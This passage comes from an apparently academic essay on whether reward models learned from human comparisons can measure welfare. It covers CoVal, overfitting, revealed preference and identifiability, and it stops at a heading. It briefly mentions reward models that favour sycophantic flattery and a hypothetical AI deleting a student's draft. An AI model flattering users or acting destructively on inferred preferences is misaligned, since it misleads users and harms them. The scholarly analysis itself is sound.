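OpenAI's CoVal, released in January 2026, tests on new raters as well as new items, but it measures what people want from AI answers rather than welfare. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each considered up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). They ranked four AI answers to each prompt, then rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria.

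For the prompt about basic income, participants tended to want evidence from real trials. On average, they also gave positive ratings to both a criterion asking for arguments for and against and one asking for a clear, one-sided stance. After the researchers removed unclear or irrelevant entries, about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained. CoVal-full keeps all of them, including those that contradict one another. CoVal-core has up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, which the researchers chose and reworded with the help of a language model.

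An answer's score on CoVal-full depends on the set $S$ of criteria that it satisfies:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{k\in S} m_k\, n_k^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable total}}$$

Here $m_k$ is the average rating of criterion $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of people who rated it. On CoVal-core, the score is the share of criteria that the answer satisfies. Both scores come from formulas rather than trained networks, so CoVal is a reward model only in a loose sense, but one can test its scores in the same way.

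The fourth root in the formula has a large effect on how ratings are aggregated. A criterion that 16 people rate at 4 on average contributes $4\times 16^{1/4}=8$, while a criterion seen only by the participant who wrote it, and rated at 10, contributes 10. A single enthusiast can therefore outweigh 16 people who are moderately in favour of something else. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that their rule isn't necessarily the best.

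#### The validation study

Participants had written their criteria after seeing the original answers, so testing the scores on those rankings would have involved leakage. The researchers therefore ran a second study with new answers to 140 of the prompts. It had 982 participants, of whom 685 had taken part in the first study and 297, from 31 countries, were new. For each prompt, people ranked three answers:

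- the answer that the crowd had ranked highest in the first study;
- a version that a language model had rewritten in up to three steps, each of which added one of the criteria;
- a version that it had rewritten in the same number of steps to be clearer and more helpful, without using the criteria.

When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. This was true for both versions of CoVal and for new as well as returning participants, so the criteria seem to reflect more than the individual preferences of the people who wrote them. The researchers also combined all the participants' rankings of the answers to each prompt into a single ranking. CoVal-full matched 75% of the comparisons in that ranking, and CoVal-core matched 76%.

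These two results are compatible, because it is easier to predict a crowd than an individual. Suppose that the average comparison splits people 70 to 30 and that the scores side with the crowd 75% of the time. They will then agree with individuals in

$$0.75\times 0.7+0.25\times 0.3=60\%$$

of cases. Larger gaps between scores also predicted people's choices better, while answers with nearly equal scores were close to a toss-up.

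On the original answers, CoVal-full matched only 61% of the crowd's comparisons and CoVal-core 58%. Those answers inspired the criteria, so it would be odd if the criteria worked better on new ones. CoVal-full's rise from 61% to 75% on the new answers doesn't measure how well the criteria generalise, because the two sets of answers were different. The original study had four answers per prompt with a wide range of scores, and the second had three with a narrower range. The narrower range should have made prediction harder, so something else probably made the new answers easier to rank.

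The obvious candidate is the answer rewritten to fit the criteria, which appears in two of the three comparisons for each prompt. If the crowd always put it first, a rule that only recognised that answer would get both of those comparisons right and, by guessing, half of the remaining ones, so it would match the crowd 83% of the time. That would still show that people like answers that do what they asked for, which is worth knowing, but not that the scores can rank answers written without the criteria in mind.

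CoVal also does not test new prompts, because each set of criteria applies to only one prompt. The criteria for an answer about basic income, for example, cannot be used to score an answer about grief.

Someone may want an AI to stay neutral about basic income without thinking that neutrality makes anybody's life better. Other criteria are closer to judgements about welfare. For a parent who wants to talk to their child about being gay, one criterion is that the AI should encourage the parent to express unconditional love. A participant might have rated this highly because it would be good for the child, good for the parent, or morally right. It is also unclear whether the criteria are people's real reasons for their rankings.

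### Errors that the tests found and missed

The hard test in ETHICS exposed models that relied on superficial cues, and the ranked lists exposed a video model that was much weaker on some comparisons than its main score suggested. In both cases, the models made errors on items where raters agreed. Held-out tests are good at finding such errors, but only on the kinds of items they contain.

Hendrycks and colleagues found other errors by making up scenarios and looking at the scores. RoBERTa-large, which got 79.5% of the normal test right, gave winning \$100,000 a score of 15.2 and winning \$101,101 a score of 11.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it predicted that 98% of people would find the smaller prize more pleasant. It also scored "My cup is half full" 1.9 points above "My cup is half empty". We can tell that something is wrong without asking raters to judge these pairs. The test accuracy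 didn't reveal the problem because it is an average over scenarios that workers wrote, and few of them can have written about winning \$101,101.

The model also rated seeing one starving child in Nigeria as worse than seeing many starving people there, and the reason is harder to identify. This may have been a quirk of the network, like the scores for prizes. But people may also feel more distress at the sight of one child than at the sight of a crowd, and the model may have learned this from its raters. The ranking may even be right if the raters were judging how unpleasant the sight would be, but it would be a serious mistake if a developer used it to decide which situation called for more help. More test pairs from similar workers could show whether the raters share the model's ranking, but not whether it is a good guide to welfare.

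None of these studies tested a model against raters who had more information or more time to think than the ones it learned from, so none could have caught a mistake that most raters share, like the one about the cherry pie.

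## Whether the model could have fitted any judgements

A lookup table that stores the winner of every comparison agrees perfectly with its raters. It would have agreed just as perfectly if they had given the opposite verdicts or chosen by tossing coins, so its agreement is not evidence about welfare. A reward model's fit may be uninformative for the same reason. To find out, developers need to know which judgements the model could not have fitted.

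### Overfitting and shuffled labels

A model overfits when it matches accidents in its training data and predicts new data worse as a result. Suppose a rater marks the lemon tart as worse than the plain biscuit because her finger slipped. A rigid model won't fit this mistake, because doing so would make it get many other cases wrong. A flexible model can make an exception for that one description, and may then misjudge similar ones.

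Neural networks are flexible enough to fit pure noise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and gave every training image a random label. An image-recognition network with about 1.6 million adjustable parameters learned all the random labels, but got only 9.8% of new images right, which is no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network again got every training image right, and it also classified 85.8% of new images correctly.

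The researchers also randomised only some of the labels. The network still fitted every label, but its accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. It had learned the real pattern and memorised the random labels. A reward model could do the same with a dataset in which some raters were careless.

Developers can run this control on a reward model by choosing the winner of each training pair with a coin toss. If the model reaches 95% accuracy on these shuffled pairs, developers can learn nothing from the same accuracy on the real training pairs. Zhang and colleagues' network began to fit random labels only after several passes through the data, so a reward model trained for the usual single pass would probably fit them much less well.

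A model can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict new data well, although statisticians used to expect otherwise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews what researchers have learned since. As some models grow, their error on new data first falls, then rises, and then falls again once they are large enough to fit every training label.

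Held-out accuracy rules out mere memorisation. But as Einsiedler (2026) argues in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, it can't distinguish a precise theory from a permissive one, because researchers have still used data to choose the version they test. If raters always chose the shorter description, a network trained on their verdicts would soon learn to favour short descriptions and would do very well on held-out pairs. If every verdict in a real set of welfare judgements were reversed, a network trained the same way would, on average, predict the reversed held-out verdicts just as well, because it would only have to reverse the scores.

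Being able to fit any judgements would be a serious flaw in a theory of welfare, but it is not a flaw in a measuring instrument. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees would have read 30 if the room had been at 30 degrees, and that is no reason to doubt the reading of 20. Likewise, a flexible reward model that passes a held-out test has tracked something real about its raters, whether or not they were right about welfare.

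### Choices that no utility function fits

In economics, a utility function rationalises a set of choices if each choice was the best available option according to that function. *GARP for Kids* traces the idea to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to study rational choice using only observable data. Sydney Afriat later gave exact conditions under which some utility function fits a person's choices, and Hal Varian refined them in 1982.

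Suppose that apples cost £1 and pears £2 on Monday, and a shopper spends £10 on two apples and four pears. On Tuesday the prices are the other way round, and she spends £10 on four apples and two pears. She could have bought Tuesday's basket on Monday for £8, and Monday's basket on Tuesday for £8. Each basket beat the other when she could afford both, so no utility function on which more fruit is better can fit her choices. (Without that assumption, a function that values every basket equally would fit any choices at all.)

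If prices had stayed the same and her budget had doubled, she would have passed whatever she bought, as long as she spent all her money, because Tuesday's basket would have been too expensive on Monday. Beatty and Crawford (2011) write in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?* that a pass may therefore be a triumph for economic theory or a warning that "almost anything goes".

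To tell which, they use a measure of predictive success that Selten (1989) analysed in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*:

$$m=r-a$$

Here $r$ is the hit rate, the share of observations that the theory gets right, and $a$ is the area, the share of all possible outcomes that it allows. A theory that allows every outcome is always right and scores $1-1=0$. One that allows a tenth of the possible outcomes and is right 70% of the time scores $0.7-0.1=0.6$.

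### Counting the verdicts that one score allows

A reward model that scores each item separately can fit only verdicts that form a ranking, since no set of scores can match a cycle. Three items make three pairs, and so $2^3=8$ possible patterns of verdicts. Two of the patterns are cycles, and the other six are rankings. For $n$ items, the share of patterns that a ranking can fit is

$$\frac{n!}{2^{\,n(n-1)/2}}$$

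| Items | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns that form a ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 38% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |
| 10 | 45 | 35 trillion | 3.6 million | about 1 in 10 million |

The claim that one score fits a rater's verdicts is therefore weak for three items and strong for ten. If 90% of raters are consistent about three items, the one-score model gets $0.90-0.75=0.15$ on Selten's measure. If only 70% are consistent about five items, the result is $0.70-0.12=0.58$, which is better evidence for the model despite the lower hit rate.

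The restriction holds however large the network is. A network with billions of parameters may be able to produce any of the 3.6 million rankings of ten items, but it can't produce any other pattern of judgements. A model that reads both items together and outputs only a verdict doesn't have this restriction.

Demanding perfect consistency over 45 comparisons would be too strict, because someone with a firm ranking who slips 5% of the time gets through all 45 without a slip only about one time in ten. Counting cycles is more sensible. Ten items contain 120 groups of three, and a rater who tossed coins would produce cycles in about 30 of them, while a single slip by an otherwise consistent rater creates at most eight.

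The Bradley-Terry formula is stricter still, because it predicts shares of raters as well as winners. If it gives A a 73% chance of beating B, and B a 73% chance of beating C, it must give A an 88% chance of beating C. With ten items, it must match 45 shares by adjusting only nine score differences. This is why the pooled model got all three shares wrong for the man who lost his job, even though the majority's verdicts formed a consistent ranking.

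Many datasets can't be used to test a one-score model this way. If each answer appears in only one comparison, the verdicts can't form a cycle, and scores can be chosen to fit any pattern. The workers who wrote the pleasantness scenarios in ETHICS ranked them, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. To run the test, developers have to ask the same rater about every pair in a set. Passing still wouldn't show that the rater's scale is welfare, since someone who ranked ten lives alphabetically by name would also be consistent.

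People who fail the test may still have a ranking of most options. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, studied choices rather than welfare judgements, using data on 102 students choosing between payment plans and ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people who lived alone. The choices of 53% of the students and all of the shoppers contained at least one cycle. Bouacida and Martin then applied a cautious rule, which ranks one option above another only if the person sometimes chose the first when the second was available and never chose the second when the first was available. Among the inconsistent people, Selten's measure averaged 0.46 out of a possible 0.58 for the students and 0.95 out of a possible 0.96 for the shoppers. On average, the rule narrowed each set to about 1.3 options.

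So inconsistent choices can still yield precise advice. Bouacida and Martin measured how precise the advice was, not whether it was good. For example, if someone chooses cigarettes whenever they are available, the rule ranks cigarettes above everything else.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

Selten's measure can mislead because it counts only exact fits. Suppose two theories describe a pair of ratings, each between 0 and 1. One allows any pair in which the second rating is higher. The other divides the square of possible pairs into a fine chequerboard and allows only the black squares. Both allow half of the possible pairs, so their areas are equal. But every pair is close to a black square, so the chequerboard theory rules out almost nothing of interest.

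Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2026), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, use an example like this to argue for measuring approximate fit. They generate random data, find the model's best fit to each random dataset, and calculate

$$\text{restrictiveness}=\frac{\text{model's average error on random data}}{\text{baseline's average error on random data}}$$

The baseline is a simple rule that any sensible model should beat. A model that can fit anything has a restrictiveness of 0, and one that fits random data no better than the baseline has a restrictiveness of 1. The theory that the second rating is higher gets about 0.30, while the chequerboard gets about 0.02.

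For real data, they use a companion measure called completeness:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{baseline's error}-\text{model's error}}{\text{baseline's error}-\text{lowest achievable error}}$$

Completeness, a measure from *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), is a model's reduction in error from a baseline, divided by the reduction that a model at the accuracy ceiling would achieve. A reward model that gets 74% of comparisons right has an error of 26%, and guessing has an error of 50%. With guessing as the baseline, the reward model is 80% complete if the accuracy ceiling is 80%, because $(50-26)/(50-20)=0.8$. If the ceiling is 95%, it is only 53% complete.

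Fudenberg and colleagues tried both measures on theories of how people value gambles. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 179 people stated what certain payment they would find as good as each of 25 lotteries. A version of prospect theory with three adjustable parameters, on which people misjudge probabilities in systematic ways, was 95% complete. But its restrictiveness was only 0.28, so it would also have removed 72% of the baseline's error on made-up data that gave better lotteries higher values. A rival theory, on which people dislike ending up with less than they expected, was more restrictive at 0.47 but only 27% complete. Prospect theory fits real people better than invented ones, but by less than one might expect from the 95% alone.

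Counting parameters would not have revealed this, since three seems like very few. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the extreme example of the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have only one parameter but can divide any number of suitably placed points into two groups in every possible way.

A large neural reward model would probably be highly complete and barely restrictive, except that it cannot produce cycles. On ETHICS, Freire and colleagues' single-direction method nearly matched the fully trained BERT-large, although it could have fitted very few other sets of judgements. Its success is therefore stronger evidence that pleasantness is a real regularity in the descriptions than its accuracy alone suggests. However, picking the best result from several models brings back some of the flexibility.

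Restrictive models may also predict better in unfamiliar cases. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes work by Andrews and colleagues in which machine-learning methods predicted the values of lotteries better than economic models did within one domain, but worse when the researchers trained them in one domain and tested them in another with different lotteries. If the same is true of welfare judgements, a flexible model trained on desserts and first dates could be unreliable on whether someone should have surgery.

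Einsiedler proposes scoring a theory before fitting it. She predicts the lottery data using parameter values that earlier research makes plausible. Prospect theory then reaches 66% of the completeness it has after fitting, and the disappointment theory reaches 3%. A philosopher could test a theory of welfare in the same way by publishing weights for pleasure, knowledge and friendship before collecting any judgements, so that the theory could not be adjusted to fit the judgements.

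### Fitting moral intuitions

Philosophers also fit theories to verdicts, usually their own. Hanson (2002), in *Why health is not special*, compares this to drawing a curve through data points. If each point may be far from the truth, it is a mistake to bend the curve through every one. He concludes that the more error we expect in our moral intuitions, the simpler the principles we should prefer. This preference "might, but need not" lead to a very general principle such as utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. If the argument carries over to reward models, developers who distrust their raters should penalise complexity more heavily.

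Powers (2024) develops the worry in *Moral Overfitting*. She defines a moral model as something that takes in the plain facts of a case and predicts what is right or wrong. Her main example is Kant, who held that we must treat humanity in every person as an end. This principle makes no distinction between men and women, yet Kant also accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. Powers does not claim to know how he reached this view, but she suggests thinking of it as an extra parameter that makes the principle fit the accepted opinions of his time. The parameter is ad hoc, and it affects other judgements, because a model that includes it will also predict that it is right for men and women to have unequal incomes and an unequal place in public life.

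She thinks ethicists still run this risk. In the literature on runaway trolleys, they revise their principles to match verdicts about ever stranger cases, including one where a tractor is also heading for the five people on the track. She recommends fitting moral models mainly to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation.

A statistician might not count the Kant example as overfitting, because the extra parameter fits a shared prejudice rather than noise. Most of Kant's contemporaries would presumably have approved of unequal incomes too, so the parameter would have improved the model's predictions of their held-out judgements. Yet the plain principle was right, even though it conflicted with what people around Kant thought about marriage. This makes the example more useful for thinking about reward models, because it suggests that simplicity can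 expose an error that improves results on a held-out test.

It would have been hard to check that at the time. Powers notes that a forecaster who predicts clouds can see that the sky is clear, whereas it is much less obvious when a model has given the wrong answer to a trolley problem. She says in a footnote that it is unclear how, or perhaps even whether, we can know that a moral model's predictions match the moral facts, and she sets the question aside. She also doubts that ethicists can use held-out tests, since they may not have enough good cases to spare. Developers can collect thousands of new judgements for such tests, but they have no better way of telling whether a model's predictions match the moral facts.

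### When welfare is complicated

The obvious reply to Hanson is that welfare may really be complicated. The rule that people are better off with whatever they want most is simple, and it matches the judgements of the 80 raters who choose the cherry pie. It needs an exception for allergies to match those of the other 20. Someone who distrusted the raters and insisted on simplicity might dismiss those 20 judgements as noise and so recommend the pie.

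A hedonist could answer that no exception is necessary, because the aim of more pleasure and less pain already favours the tart and the complexity lies in the facts about allergies. This is fair, but it shows that a theory's simplicity depends on how we write it down. "Maximise pleasure" is two words long, but a function that worked out someone's pleasure from a description of their life would be very complicated. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the general point that a description can be short in one language and long in another, so there is no neutral fact about which individual model is simplest. If an objective list theory with several items is true, a theory with only one of them is wrong, however simple it is.

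Statistical theory gives less support to simplicity than people often assume. Under its central theorem, if a class of models is simple enough and there is enough data, a model's training error is a good guide to its error on new cases of the same kind. A bad model will therefore probably have a high training error, but every model in the class may be bad. The theorem doesn't imply that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Recent explanations of why large networks predict well rely instead on the simplicity of the model that training finds, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity to good predictions.

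Powers would use simplicity only to break ties, which seems about right. A complication can also be justified if it predicts cases that nobody had in mind when they added it. If an exception for cherry allergies is part of a real regularity, something like it should help to predict judgements about nut allergies and dangerous medicines, especially from raters who have been told about the risk. If it helps only with this woman and her cherries, it is probably ad hoc. Kant's extra parameter would have passed this test among his contemporaries, and giving them more information might not have changed the result, since their mistake about women did not come only from missing facts.

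## Whether the judgements fix one account of welfare

A reward model can predict new judgements well and still be wrong about welfare, even if its form is too rigid to have fitted most other sets of judgements. Raters' judgements depend both on what is good for people and on the errors raters make, and a model's mistake about one can cancel out its mistake about the other. Identifiability is the question of whether the data single out one underlying function or leave several that fit equally well.

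Suppose a woman has written her first novel and sent it to a friend. The friend could call the book brilliant and predict that publishers will fight over it, or say that the opening is good but the second half needs rewriting. Developers ask raters which reply would be better for her, and 73% choose the flattering one. Raters also tend to choose flattery in similar cases. Perhaps flattery is better for her and the raters judge well, or perhaps frankness is better and the raters are biased towards anything that sounds kind.

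### Two explanations of the same choices

Let $w$ be how much better the flattering reply is for the novelist, and let $b$ be the raters' bias towards flattery. If the two simply add up inside the Bradley-Terry formula, the share of raters who choose flattery is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w+b)}}$$

| Account | $w$ | $b$ | Predicted share choosing flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery is better and raters judge well | 1 | 0 | 73% |
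| The replies are equally good and raters are biased | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Frankness is better and raters are very biased | −1 | 2 | 73% |

If the bias always accompanies flattery, the three accounts make the same predictions about every future choice, so they have the same accuracy and calibration on any held-out test. Recruiting more raters would give a more precise estimate of $w+b$ but would not separate $w$ from $b$.

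An ordinary reward model has no term for bias, so $b$ is zero and the whole preference counts as value. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how an assistant's learned reward favours agreement if raters favour answers that affirm the user's stance. A high score for flattery would not show that flattery is good for people, because the formula already excludes the possibility that the raters were biased. Interpreting raters this way rationalises their mistakes by crediting them with values that make those mistakes look sound.

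The accounts would predict different choices if the bias varied with something that doesn't affect the novelist's welfare. For example, tired raters might choose flattery more often than rested ones. But somebody would still have to decide that tiredness distorts judgement and rest doesn't, and the choices alone don't show that.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ describes what the person values, by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns those values into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi$ that results:

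$$p(R)=\pi$$

The theorem is that for any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to $\pi$. The proof takes one line, because one such planner outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. In the novelist's case, this planner describes raters who would choose flattery no matter what was good for her.

Most of the theorem's assumptions favour the observer, which makes the result stronger. The observer understands the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. The person's behaviour contains no randomness. The observer lacks only a restriction on what the planner can be. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about what a person wants, but the same argument applies if $R$ is what is good for the novelist and $p$ is the way raters arrive at their verdicts.

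An AI that can't tell which reward function is right also can't rule out a large shortfall by choosing a cautious plan. Suppose its possible plans score from −5 to 5 on one reward function, and the exact opposite of that function also fits the evidence. A plan that scores 5 on the first function falls 10 short of the best score on the second, while a plan that scores 0 falls 5 short on both. The AI therefore can't guarantee a shortfall of less than 5, half the worst possible.

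### Why simplicity doesn't help

To find out whether preferring simpler accounts would help, Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce both the planner and the reward function. They then described three absurd accounts of a person that always fit:

- The person values nothing and just behaves as they do.
- The person values each action they take, at the moment they take it, and always does what they value most.
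- The person disvalues each action they take, and always does what they value least.

Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. These three accounts contain almost nothing else, so they are among the shortest that fit.

If we reverse the sign of every value in the true account, whatever it is, and have the planner treat each value as its opposite, the behaviour stays the same and the program hardly changes in length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who wants to be happy and is fairly good at it from someone who wants to be miserable and is very bad at it.

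These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take only a short program. Someone could design a language in which the true account is a single character, but only if they already knew the true account. The claim that any account people would find sensible is longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it because a sensible account has to specify the strength of every bias. It would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that views of what counts as rational differ between cultures and even from one day to the next. The conjecture is plausible, but the result about opposite values doesn't depend on it.

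Nobody would seriously propose that the novelist's raters always choose what they think is worst. The second absurd account, that whatever people choose is better, is harder to dismiss because an ordinary reward model assumes nearly the same thing. The model differs only in that it allows for random slips and must give each item a single score.

### Evidence beyond choices

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of David Hume's claim that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. That description seems too strong. What a person wants is presumably a fact about their mind, and other evidence may reveal it when behaviour doesn't.

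Their appendix gives an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only four tens would beat. She stays in the hand, perhaps because she wants to win the money and has worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold the other two tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. In this hand, opposite motives lead to the same move. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell the motives apart, because she calculates odds from the cards in one case and reads Bob's manner in the other. However, the inspector would have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

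Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards might also settle it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but point out that we interpret such observations using many assumptions we have already made about people.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, worked out when an observer can detect bias by interfering. Their user tries several options repeatedly and learns which works best, but sometimes misperceives the results. Suppose the user takes a success for a success with probability $u$, and a failure for a success with probability $v$. An option that really succeeds at a rate $\mu$ will then seem to succeed at the rate

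$$u\mu+v(1-\mu)$$

Suppose frank advice helps a writer 80% of the time and flattery 40%. A user who always misjudges whether a response helped ($u=0$, $v=1$) will think frankness helps 20% of the time and flattery 60%. Biechy and colleagues proved that this user's choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an accurate user for whom the rates are 20% and 60%, if both start with the same beliefs and explore in the same way. However long an observer watches, no test that uses choices alone can reliably do better than a coin toss at telling the two users apart.

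Interference can expose confirmation bias, in which a user who is confident about an option dismisses evidence against it. The observer makes the favoured option fail repeatedly. An accurate user eventually gives it up, while a sufficiently confident biased user continues to choose it. This method can't detect every bias. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly will see a run of failures just as an accurate user does, so the test can't tell them apart. It is still an open question whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without interfering.

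The larger difficulty for welfare is that the observer has to know the option has failed. Researchers can set the reward to zero in a simulation, but nobody can set the reward for a message to a novelist to zero without already knowing something about what is good for her.

The time people take to choose is another source of evidence. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, studied cases where a default setting distorts choices, so the share of people who choose an option doesn't show how many truly prefer it. But people tend to decide faster the further they are from indifference. Researchers who have choices and response times under two defaults that push in opposite directions can recover the true shares. The method assumes that both defaults push a truly indifferent person equally hard, and that this person decides equally fast under both. On a dataset that also included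 a neutral presentation, the recovered shares came very close to the real ones. So researchers can sometimes separate bias from preference in practice, given extra data and an explicit assumption. For a rater who likes kind words, it is less obvious what the opposite push would be, or what a neutral presentation of flattery would look like.

### Assuming something about people

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to adopt normative assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these assumptions, but people evidently share many of them, since they routinely judge what others want and when others are mistaken, and their judgements often agree.

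Psychology can make such assumptions more specific. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long tasks take, which explains the behaviour without assuming that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. Choosing the wrong bias can do harm, though. An AI that attributed the late nights to a love of short-term rewards might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

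Shah and colleagues tried to have an AI learn the biases instead, using simulated agents that moved around a grid towards rewards. In one version the AI knew what the agents valued in some tasks, and in the other it assumed they were close to optimal. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning method with a neural network that imitated it. That loss was a technical problem that better networks may well reduce.

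Using cases with known values is more promising for reward models. Developers could collect comparisons in which nearly everyone is confident, on reflection, that a flattering and a frank reply are equally good for the recipient. If 60% of raters choose flattery in those cases, the bias is about 0.4, and flattery really is better for the novelist by about 0.6. If 88% do, the bias is about 2, and frankness is better for her by about 1. These cases could therefore separate the two explanations that no held-out test could. The method works only if the bias is the same in both sets of cases. Shah and colleagues think that people plan alike in variations of one task but probably have different biases in different tasks. The method also assumes that some welfare judgements are correct, which a thoroughgoing sceptic won't grant.

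Developers may not need an exact figure for the bias. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward function that fits the feedback and choosing whatever does best in the worst case among them. Suppose developers can defend the claim that the bias towards flattery lies between 0 and 2. Then $w$ for the novelist lies between −1 and 1, which doesn't settle whether flattery is better. But if 95% of raters favour a flattering reply in another case, $w+b$ is about 3, so $w$ is between 1 and 3 and flattery is better under every remaining account. Without a limit on the bias, opposite reward functions stay in the set and the worst case is as bad as Armstrong and Mindermann found. The result depends mostly on the assumption about bias, so developers should state it and argue for it.

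Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists and machine-learning researchers face the same identification problem when they infer preferences from behaviour. In some fields, it is good enough to assume that people choose roughly sensibly. Google Maps, for example, learned people's route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve its recommended routes by 16–24%. The assumption seems reasonable for travellers, because someone who takes a bad road usually finds out the same day. It seems less reasonable for raters who judge strangers' lives, because they rarely find out whether they were right.

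### Values that explain other values

Paul de Font-Reaulx thinks that values have a rational structure that makes them easier to learn than many researchers assume. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) is mainly about what he calls the value generalisation problem. People care about far more things than they ever have occasion to show, so an AI has to predict most of their values from a small sample. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, because it would threaten other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as his health.

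The same structure connects more ordinary values. Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they value. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 10 to Miriam, and she believes a vaccination will cut her risk from 20% to 5%. If she doesn't care about vaccinations for their own sake, this one is worth $(0.20-0.05)\times 10=1.5$ to her. An AI can infer how much she values the vaccination from how much she dislikes flu, or the reverse. It can also infer that she wouldn't want a new disease that nobody has caught yet.

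This is a good answer to the generalisation problem but only a partial answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. De Font-Reaulx treats underdetermination as a separate problem, which he thinks prior information can reduce. A shopper who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies or may have mistaken the can for tuna. If the AI already knows that he hates anchovies, a mistake is more likely. But the AI presumably learned this from other things he did or said, which it had to interpret first. The structure also does not exclude a complete reversal. If every basic value changes sign, so does every value that depends on them, and a planner that seeks the worst outcome by these reversed values produces the same behaviour.

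The structure is more useful against local errors, which are the errors developers have reason to worry about. A score for flattery alone gives them nothing to investigate, but a structured model might show that raters choose flattery because they expect it to keep the novelist writing. Whether flattery does keep her writing is a factual question. If it doesn't, much of the case for flattery disappears, leaving a smaller disagreement about how much her pleasure on reading the reply is worth.

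De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when a value depends on a false belief. In his example, someone values smoking only because they think it has a negligible effect on their health. This question is hard for a model of what people currently want but, on most theories of welfare, much easier for a model of welfare, since the AI can substitute the true risks and recalculate.

### Ann, Ben and the size of a unit

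Even if developers establish what is good for each person separately, they may be unable to add the results together. Suppose option X gives Ann +1 and Ben −2, and option Y gives both of them zero. The total for X is −1, so Y is better. If Ann's numbers are all tripled, her gain from X becomes +3, the total becomes +1, and X is better. Yet Ann still prefers X and Ben still prefers Y. Tripling Ann's numbers also wouldn't change which gambles she should accept, so developers can't tell from her choices which scale is right.

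Bradley-Terry scores can't settle it either, because their unit reflects how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters to them. Ann may waver between X and Y because both affect things that matter a great deal to her, while Ben may be certain of his choice when only a minor nuisance is at stake.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example in which nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous medical advice. Because the choice frequencies are almost equal, a formula that infers the size of an improvement from how often people choose it treats the two improvements as almost equally large. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method that learns only which answer is better can always find the best language model, even for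 a single person with consistent preferences, because the comparisons don't show whether a gain on one prompt outweighs a loss on another.

In one study, five raters said how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. They gave a high amount for a pair in which one answer was only a spreadsheet error message, and a low amount for a pair in which both answers correctly explained what a nuclear family is. On held-out pairs, a model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. The test favours the model trained on amounts, since it learned from the same kind of data, but the result still suggests that people can report something about the size of an improvement that their choices leave out.

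The amounts given by two raters, Ann and Ben, are not directly comparable. Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. This is reasonable for estimating one developer's preferences, which is their purpose. For welfare, it would assume an answer to the disputed question of how to compare different people's welfare. If Ann's amounts vary three times as widely as Ben's, dividing corrects a distortion if the reason is that she is richer, but erases a real difference if she has three times as much at stake.

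### Whether happiness scales support comparisons

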